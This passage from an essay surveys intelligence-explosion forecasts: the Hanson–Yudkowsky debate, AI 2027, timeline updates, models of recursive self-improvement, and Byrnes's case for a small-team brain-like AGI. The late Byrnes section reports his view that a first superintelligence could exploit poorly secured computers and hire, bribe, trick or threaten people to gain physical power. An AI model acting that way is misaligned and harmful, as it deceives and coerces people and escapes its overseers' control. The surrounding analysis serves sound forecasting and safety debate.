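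A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leader is, either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that spends exponentially more on compute with a follower on a fixed budget that still benefits from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap eventually disappears on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the score has no maximum, the gap disappears only when the score grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow rate, where C is compute. The same model can be scored both ways. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability adds less than one percentage point but cuts failures by a factor of ten. Under one common scaling law, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute, so a leader with 90 times its rival's compute could keep making half as many mistakes, even as both approached 100%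 reliability.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made few dated forecasts, so any score depends partly on how you read their claims, but some questions now have fairly clear answers.

| Question in 2008 | Closer so far | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Would collecting knowledge by hand, as in Cyc, be a promising route? | Yudkowsky | Language models learned from raw text and made no use of Cyc |
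| Would whole brain emulation come before other AI? | Yudkowsky | Nobody has emulated a human brain |
| Would advanced AI need a great deal of hardware? | Hanson | The best models need enormous data centres |
| Would projects adopt common designs and share improvements? | Hanson | Rival companies all build on the transformer |
| Would AI depend on what people had already learned? | Mostly Hanson | Language models train on a large part of everything people have written |
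| Could AIs exchange what they have learned? | Disputed | It is easy between relatives and harder between strangers |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Disputed | One design did most of the work, but only with huge resources |

The least accurate prediction was probably Yudkowsky's guess that a 2008 desktop computer could run a human-level mind. In its defense, running a trained model takes far less computing than training one, and a modest language model now fits on a laptop. But those small models are much weaker than the best ones, and most can't keep learning after training. Yudkowsky later said researchers used so much compute because they weren't clever enough to do without it. That may be true, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to test.

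In 2008, AI looked more like the incompatible projects Yudkowsky described, but designs have since converged, as Hanson expected. An improvement to the transformer can now help with speech, images and text. Hall expected an AI project to get most of its improvements from outsiders, which also fits what happened. OpenAI built on Google's design and then needed DeepMind to correct its training recipe.

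Whether AIs can exchange what they have learned is harder to judge. Developers routinely download someone else's base model and train it for a new job, attach an image network to a language model, or average the parameters of two models, all of which resembles Hanson's market in parts. But averaging generally works only when both models started as copies of the same one, and companies usually train new flagship models from scratch, without reusing their rivals' parameters or even their own. Nobody can simply move one network's knowledge of chemistry into an unrelated network. Yudkowsky had expected sharing to take a fair amount of work even between AIs that the same programmers had built on the same architecture, and to be much harder between different designs. For parameters, that was too pessimistic about closely related models but about right for unrelated ones.

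He seems to have missed that AIs could share knowledge in plain language. A model can train on another's written answers even if the two have different designs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, a company can hardly sell access to an AI without leaking some of the AI's knowledge.

The evidence is most mixed on how many insights AI would need. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated AI from superhuman ability. Hanson expected generality to need thousands of good modules. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support Yudkowsky's view, as does the range of subjects that one fairly simple design can handle. In Hanson's favour, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements to GPT-3.

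If researchers in 2008 had been given the transformer paper but not modern chips, they would have had a design whose advantage is modest on small computers. With a warehouse of modern chips but no paper, they could have trained huge LSTMs, hundreds of times less efficient than transformers of that size. To get much further, they would have needed both, along with several years of work on making large training runs stable. So a few insights did account for most of the progress, as Yudkowsky expected, but they didn't give their discoverers control of the field. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and OpenAI credited hundreds for their work on GPT-4.

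Hanson's lead is most likely to shrink on the question of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, whereas language models first learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Reasoning training combines the two approaches. A model first learns from human text, then practises on problems with checkable answers. This practice already improves models a great deal in mathematics and programming. It could also change who benefits, because any company can collect public text, but only the company that runs the practice has the results, unless it publishes them or sells access to the model.

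## Models of an explosion inside one laboratory or state project, 2024 to 2026

AI research suits reasoning training unusually well because a program can check whether a change to the training code makes a small model learn faster. A company can therefore let its AI try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Since about 2024, most new models of an intelligence explosion have started from this possibility. They feature a large company rather than a small team with a seed AI. The company has enormous data centres and one of the world's best AI models, and it gradually hands its research over to copies of that model.

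These newer models are closer to Drexler's automated research than to Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, because nobody has to understand how intelligence works and the AI mostly improves its successor rather than itself. But Drexler expected many groups to share the research, whereas here one organisation does it and can keep the results.

### OpenBrain and its rivals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known version, is a story that follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month until it builds a superintelligence in late 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

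AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose latest public model took 10^27 operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. OpenBrain's new data centres will allow a training run ten times as large. The company concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of both China and its American competitors. The other companies are three to nine months behind.

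The story measures OpenBrain's advantage by how much its AIs speed up algorithmic progress. A speed of 3 means the company makes as much progress in one month as it would in three without AI.

| Time in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better at coding than any human | 4 |
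| Mid-2027 | Improved versions of Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues built Chollet's bottlenecks into these numbers. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, yet research goes only four times as fast. The copies still have to wait for experiments to run, and each additional programmer helps less.

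The table also shows how an ordinary lead could become a large one. In September 2027, a rival six months behind OpenBrain would have just reached Agent-3, so it would be working at 4 times the normal speed while OpenBrain worked at 50 times.

China closes most of this gap by stealing a model. Its government gathers chips at one huge site with about 10% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one leading American company has. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, and by the autumn China's leading project is only about two months behind. Theft is an extreme form of spillover, because the thief gets a trained model without discovering the method or paying for the training. But theft doesn't supply the chips needed to run as many copies, and a stolen model soon becomes outdated if its original owner is progressing ten times as fast as before.

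In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter in relations between countries. That would make a lead harder to keep, because whoever is ahead would have to protect their secrets from AIs only slightly worse than their own.

OpenBrain pulls far ahead of the rest of the economy, but its managers are afraid to slow down because a competitor is close behind, so even this story isn't quite the local takeoff that Hanson argued against. The speeds in the table are estimates, and the story is mainly an account of what would follow if they were right.

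### The forecast of November 2026

Kokotajlo and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, also publish regular forecasts. One milestone they forecast is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

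Three months later they changed their minds much more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the story. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

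Speeding up a company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes more than making its staff 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computers. For example, if staff and computers contributed equally and the computers stayed the same, the staff would have to become nearly three times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a company would have a "superhuman AI researcher". By this they mean AI so good that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They tried several methods:

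| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research from each step in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
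| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

All of them now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These methods draw heavily on the same few measurements, several of them from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When an estimate falls in a range that a model gave less than a 4% chance, either the model or the estimate could be wrong. METR's range is wide enough that AI's real contribution could be much smaller than 1.7. Still, the forecasters had been moving in the same direction since the spring, and other evidence also points to faster progress in 2026.

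Lifland and colleagues have kept the story's assumption about rivals. They think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a researcher, and perhaps its weights.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what other conditions an explosion requires. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute.

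Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 1% more rain gives a farmer 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to rain is 0.5.

Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways:

1. Directly, because each discovery changes how hard the next one is. Old ideas may suggest new ones, but the easy ideas also run out.
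2. Through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research.

To get the strength of the second effect, you multiply the elasticities along the chain. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves and C the capability of AI, the acceleration is self-sustaining when

(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

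Suppose that algorithms 1% better speed up discovery by 0.4% directly. They also raise AI capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%. The total is 0.4 + (0.2 × 2) = 0.8, so the process slows down. If AI then becomes twice as useful for research, the total rises to 0.4 + (0.4 × 2) = 1.2. Here is how long each doubling in efficiency takes if the first takes a year:

| Total elasticity | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
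|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into less than eight years. The elasticities would change long before that.

The total plays the same role as the exponent in Yudkowsky's 1998 equation, but Cunningham and colleagues divide it into parts that people could measure. Bostrom's equation, by contrast, is true by definition. The model by Cunningham and colleagues also shows a possibility missing from Good's argument, that a company could automate all of its AI research and still see progress slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AIs became better at finding them.

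### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI had reached this threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They started with two estimates from earlier research. The first was that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year while research effort also roughly tripled, so they assumed that 1% more effort eventually produces 1% better algorithms. The second was that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For the loop to sustain itself, each point therefore has to increase research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

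The actual gain was probably smaller. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time the index had risen 16 points, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold on average over that period, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

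Cunningham and colleagues think even the engineers' figure of four is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that Anthropic's researchers have plausibly become more than twice as productive, because they now merge eight times as much code a day. Doubling productivity over the same 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4% per point.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. Estimates of annual algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times, for small training runs, to 10 times, for everything that goes into a model. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the lower figure raises the threshold to about 42% and the higher one lowers it to about 7%, which even a 9% gain would exceed. The threshold may also need to be higher because research effort may now be growing much faster than algorithms have been improving. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its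 research compute spent on running coding AIs internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and each new point probably helps more than the last. So this calculation is decent evidence that AI hadn't started a self-sustaining acceleration by early 2026, but it provides very little evidence about 2027.

Even if an acceleration starts, it may not last. AI may learn to improve only some parts of training, and the other parts would then become bottlenecks of the kind Chollet described. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

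Some evidence suggests that AIs run out of easy improvements quickly. METR (2026) studied a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each further 1% improvement took human contributors very roughly $2,500 worth of work. METR then spent more than $10,000 on AI agents. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but beyond a budget of at most about $3,000, human work produced more improvement per dollar. These tests, from July 2026, were preliminary, and better models have come out since.

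Compute could also hold the process back, because many past discoveries helped only large training runs. An AI might find excellent algorithms that its company lacks the chips to use. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this pattern can support arguments for or against an explosion. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs simply because they kept getting more compute. If compute stopped growing, they or their AIs might look for methods that work well with less.

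### One company or the whole field?

Cunningham and colleagues say their model can describe either a whole economy or a single AI company. In one version, more capable AI produces more output, which pays for more chips. That output can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue.

Their calculation, though, combines the rate of algorithmic progress in models built across the industry, the worldwide growth in chips, and the growth in staff and gain in productivity at leading companies. The 15% threshold therefore doesn't quite apply to either Anthropic or the field as a whole. A company's algorithms improve partly because others publish theirs, so the calculation may overstate the contribution of its own research.

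A toy example shows how much this matters. Suppose five equal companies share every discovery, the total elasticity is 1.2, and efficiency doubles in the first year. Now one company stops publishing but keeps reading what the others publish:

- After a year, it is only about two months ahead, because it still shares the discoveries of the other four, which do most of the research.
- If that company instead does four-fifths of all the research, it is nearly four years ahead after the first year.
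- If all five equal companies become secretive and none of their work overlaps, each of them takes five years to double its efficiency.

The elasticity is the same in all three cases, so a self-sustaining acceleration doesn't by itself determine whether one company pulls away. The leader's share of the field's research matters more at first. In practice, rivals often make the same discoveries independently, so secrecy would have smaller drawbacks and smaller benefits than in this example.

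Recent history suggests that an acceleration at one company does reach others, after a delay. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed around mid-to-late 2024, but that the acceleration was really at OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, and it caught up. The comment suggests that this may have been the same acceleration arriving late, rather than a result of coding agents helping with research. If so, METR's estimate for Anthropic is weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement than the AI Futures Project thought.

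Cunningham and colleagues still worry about how a real acceleration would affect competition. Companies that differ only slightly in skill could end up with very different capabilities.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Few companies share such figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on. The loss, or log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

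Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. At these rates, loss fell further in the nine months after February than in the three years before it.

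An early intelligence explosion might look like this, but there are more ordinary explanations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The ratio of seven is therefore high partly because the earlier period was slow.

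An anonymous commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a fuller account. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its pretraining problems then, it could have applied two years of ordinary human research and put a lot of unused compute to work within a few months. This fits the date of the bend well. On this account, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration should continue, so the next year or two of data should help to distinguish the two explanations.

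Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's early research on scaling before he helped found Anthropic, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Both companies want common measures that could help them slow down together. Pachocki admits that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, so in this case concern about safety led to the release of information that would otherwise have been kept private for competitive reasons.

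In Pachocki's view, the intelligence of AI systems comes from a simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. He writes that the techniques built around this process mostly harness that intelligence, though from a distance they may look like a diverse set, each aimed at a particular ability. If he is right, an explosion inside OpenAI would be a rapid improvement in how well one company trains predictors, and it wouldn't need a plan of how the parts of a mind should fit together.

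### Reasons to expect something slower

*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, includes forecasts by Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

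Erdil has argued for years that AI research needs more than clever researchers. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett predicted that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work throughout the economy rather than from automating research. They thought research depends so heavily on experiments and equipment that a large increase in thinking alone would soon run into other limits. On this view, AI could still cause explosive economic growth, but only if many industries took part. A single laboratory would have trouble getting far ahead of the rest of the world because it would depend on others for chips, data and customers.

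Erdil's 20% is high for such an extraordinary event, but Lifland and colleagues estimate at least a 35% chance that AI of roughly that ability will arrive a year sooner.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

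Cunningham and colleagues describe something similar in their model, which distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The narrow abilities alone are enough to keep the research loop going. A company's own research could therefore accelerate, with spectacular results in mathematics and programming, while its AI improved much more slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

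That would make domination by one company harder but not impossible, because some narrow abilities are dangerous. Hacking is one, since a program can check whether a break-in has worked. An AI that is superhuman only at research might also discover how to learn open-ended tasks from much less data, which would narrow that gap. Their argument is strongest for the economy as a whole, which changes only as fast as millions of organisations do, and weaker for a laboratory that is the main user of its own AI.

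### A government project

A government could also put one organisation in the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less.

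Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, rather than leave AGI development to start-ups, and that a few hundred of the most important researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might work with the government as defence contractors do, or in a joint venture, and did not necessarily expect it to nationalise them.

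In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The recommendation included long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, so despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the plan could have left several companies building several systems with public money.

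Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a more careful analysis of whether to merge these efforts. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considered the obvious benefit, that a single project has no Western competitor to race against. It found this less convincing than it sounds:

- Teams inside the project might race one another.
- Governments could restrain a race between separate companies by regulating them.
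- Competition can also push companies to be safer, if customers or governments reward it.

Forethought concluded that it was very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommended working on making either arrangement go well. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case, in which a large enough intelligence explosion turns the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government. This is roughly Bostrom's singleton, possibly owned by a government or a coalition. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores what a joint project of several governments might look like.

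By the end of 2026, the United States had not started anything like the project Aschenbrenner predicted. It invested in public computing, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported plans for nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, including one with 100,000 Nvidia chips. But the government planned to build them with technology companies, not to replace the companies' own work.

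In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its standards are voluntary and include independent audits, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This policy leaves the companies separate. A serious attack or a sudden Chinese advance could quickly change it, and Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed.

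### What a merger would combine

A merger would change who controls the work. It would also pool chips, staff and trade secrets, and remove the delay before one company learns what another has found. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the president shuts down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and transfers most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

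That is 2.5 times as much compute, but by the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to existing models, it would raise a test score of 50% only to about 58%. The change in the field's research matters more. As in the example of the five companies, a project that does most of the research and hides it can get years ahead of the others, at least until someone steals its work.

Merging laboratories doesn't give them a design for general intelligence. The merged project would start with several incompatible models, and its directors would have to choose one, train a new one or keep several. If nobody knew which approach would work, the directors would have good reason to try more than one.

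The original Manhattan Project was one organisation with one goal, but it worked on two bomb designs and several ways of producing the material for them because the scientists couldn't tell in advance which would succeed.

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been training separate large models. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. They were transformers, like the models both laboratories and most of their competitors were already building.

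## The renewed case for one undiscovered design, 2025 to 2026

Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion inside one company assume that the company will cause it by improving its language models. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects language models to fall short and a different kind of AI to replace them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that a small group with a few chips could build the replacement, and that it could become superintelligent before most people had heard of it. He knew that Yudkowsky had expected something similar in 2008, and that most AI safety researchers now think events have nearly or completely refuted that view.

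### A learning algorithm nobody has found

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People found companies, invent sciences and fly to the Moon without help from anything more intelligent. They do it all with one brain design, which evolved for none of these things.
2. Most of this ability comes from the cortex, which is more or less one learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. It starts out random and has to learn.
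3. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated.
4. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories, which disagree, and the simulations based on them have no practical use.
5. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't found.
6. Language models don't have it, and more data, compute and training won't give it to them.
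7. Once someone gets it to do anything impressive, very little work will remain before superintelligence.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is more doubtful. One reader who had modelled other parts of the brain thought the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer, and that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. If so, researchers could add the missing parts to a language model instead of replacing it. The third step also allows for many discoveries rather than one. Another reader pointed out that the genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations, each of which might take years to find.

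Much of the argument depends on the sixth step, which Byrnes states as a belief without defending it. He does explain what he thinks is missing, which is the ability to learn on the job. When a company wants to use AI in a new industry, many economists expect people to do the research needed to adapt the AI, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would need neither, because it would learn as it worked, just as a person handed the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours.

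A reader replied that this makes little difference if AIs can adapt one another quickly and cheaply. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. People who expect language models to run one tend to imagine collecting thousands of emails from restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant to practise in. Human owners have never needed either, and for many jobs the data doesn't exist.

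### How little it might take

Byrnes puts numbers on his view, but they are guesses. He bases the hardware figure largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

| | The language model route, as Byrnes describes it | Byrnes's guess for the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Work between the first impressive results and superintelligence | Millions of person-years, which he attributes to *AI 2027* | 0 to 30 person-years |
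| Hardware for training | Giant data centres | About one consumer graphics card |
| Groups able to train one | About five giant companies | Tens of thousands, once the method is known |

Byrnes also guesses that the new design will need less than a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A thousandth is about 2 × 10^22 operations, which would take over six years on a card that sustains 10^14 operations a second. He thinks training on one card might take many months, so he must be hoping for a much larger saving. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

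He expects so little further work because the new design won't learn mainly by imitation. Language models acquire useful abilities early by copying what people have written, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. Most of the difficulty would come before it did anything notable, and whatever brought it to human level should take it further. Its developers could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

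In Byrnes's account, language models make the jump sharper. Christiano had argued that someone always builds and sells a slightly worse version first. But a brain-like system that converses worse than an ordinary chatbot would have few customers, however promising its design. Early aeroplanes similarly improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. Byrnes therefore expects the new design to remain an obscure research topic until perhaps two years before superintelligence, or much less. He can't rule out a single training run that goes all the way to superintelligence.

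The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply under the post. He pointed out that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimated that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. That increase is small if training starts on one graphics card but large if the first working version already fills a data centre.

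Greenblatt thinks early versions of the algorithm Byrnes imagines might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and that researchers would need a long time to close the gap. By Byrnes's own figures, a system a thousand times less efficient than the one he imagines would need about as much compute as GPT-4, which a rich company could afford but a group in a basement couldn't. So even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, one of the companies that already lead could still be the first to build it.

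### A local takeoff, and then tens of thousands of builders

Byrnes uses Bostrom's equation to explain how he differs from most people who expect a fast takeoff. They think AI is hard to improve and getting harder, but that AIs will add research effort even faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes thinks that, with the right design, AI will be easy to improve from the first impressive results to superintelligence, so progress would be very fast even if research effort stayed the same.

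His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, and the system he describes isn't a seed AI. He expects an AI that can do excellent AI research to be good at nearly everything else, because both depend on the same general ability. By the time it could redesign itself, the decisive jump would already have happened, and self-improvement would only shorten the last part.

This gives a small group a way to get far ahead without Hanson's thousands of good modules. The group would supply one learning algorithm, which would learn the rest. Nobody else would be preparing for it, because the system would have looked unimpressive until shortly before it pulled ahead. Byrnes doubts that its developers would sell it or even use it much themselves, since they could spend the same time making it far better. Because training would be cheap, they also wouldn't need to show results to raise money.

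But the features that let a small group win would also let many others follow. If training takes a few chips and a few weeks, anyone who knows the method can repeat it, and even a government that watches every large data centre might miss them. Byrnes expects researchers to develop most of the method in public, by publishing papers and code for small demonstrations, and he thinks regulating such work would be almost hopeless.

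Whether this is a local takeoff then depends on the last few steps. At the top of Byrnes's range, 30 person-years, a team of 15 would need two years, which is long enough for people to leave or talk. At the bottom, the leader's advantage lasts until others hear what happened and do their own training run. If they already have most of the method, that could take weeks.

Byrnes thinks a few weeks might be enough. He expects the first superintelligence to find huge unused opportunities, such as poorly secured computers and profitable trades, and to use each gain to make the next. Several readers doubted that it could act so quickly while it still depended on human power stations and factories. Byrnes replied that it could hire, bribe, trick or threaten people into doing the physical work.

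Cheap training lets more groups build the system, but whoever owns the most chips can still do the most with it. If one copy of the AI needs only one chip, a company with a million chips can run about a million copies as soon as it learns the method. The original group would therefore have to act, or acquire a lot of chips, before the method leaked.

### Would someone have found it already?

Byrnes admits that technologies that could be enormously profitable rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is further from the end. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are weak precedents for AI because none of them had attracted anything like as much money and talent.

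Greenblatt thought the stronger objection was that a weaker version of the new design would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models. They could train a brain-like system on vast amounts of human writing to get something useful sooner, even though brains don't learn that way. The new design would then merge into the existing trend. Byrnes doubted that this training would help. A person who hears something baffling asks what it means, and he thought a habit of repeating it instead would hinder understanding.

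Another reader argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps fairly soon, the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. By this argument, researchers who found half of them should get something that half works. A third reader answered that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps too, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

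The evolutionary argument seems stronger for people who invent their own designs than for people who copy the brain, for whom the steam engine seems a better comparison. But a copied steam engine usually turns a wheel even if it leaks, and at least one partial copy of the cortex would very likely do something worth paying for.

In his 2025 comments, Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress would arrive before AIs could fully automate AI research. He gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips would take its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI.

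### Would it be just another kind of machine learning?

Some people accept that a new design will come but expect it to change little. Byrnes replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously, citing the different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers. The measurements by Gundlach and colleagues support his use of that difference as a precedent.

But the precedent also counts against Byrnes, because the transformer's advantage came mostly with scale, while his case depends on a design that is already far better on a handful of chips. One reader added that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which could mean that most gains now come from scale. Another replied that the designs might share a limitation because they all take the same general approach.

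Greenblatt had also argued that language models have a fairly simple core but still took years of further work. This led Byrnes (2026) to examine how much that work had achieved, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimated that, apart from the transformer and DeepMind's correction to the training recipe, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He attributed much of the remaining progress to better data and to engineering that keeps ever larger groups of chips in use.

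One of his checks was nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
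| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |

He concluded that once people have a good design, they get close to its limits fairly quickly. If the next design needs little data and few chips, most other causes of slow progress will disappear too.

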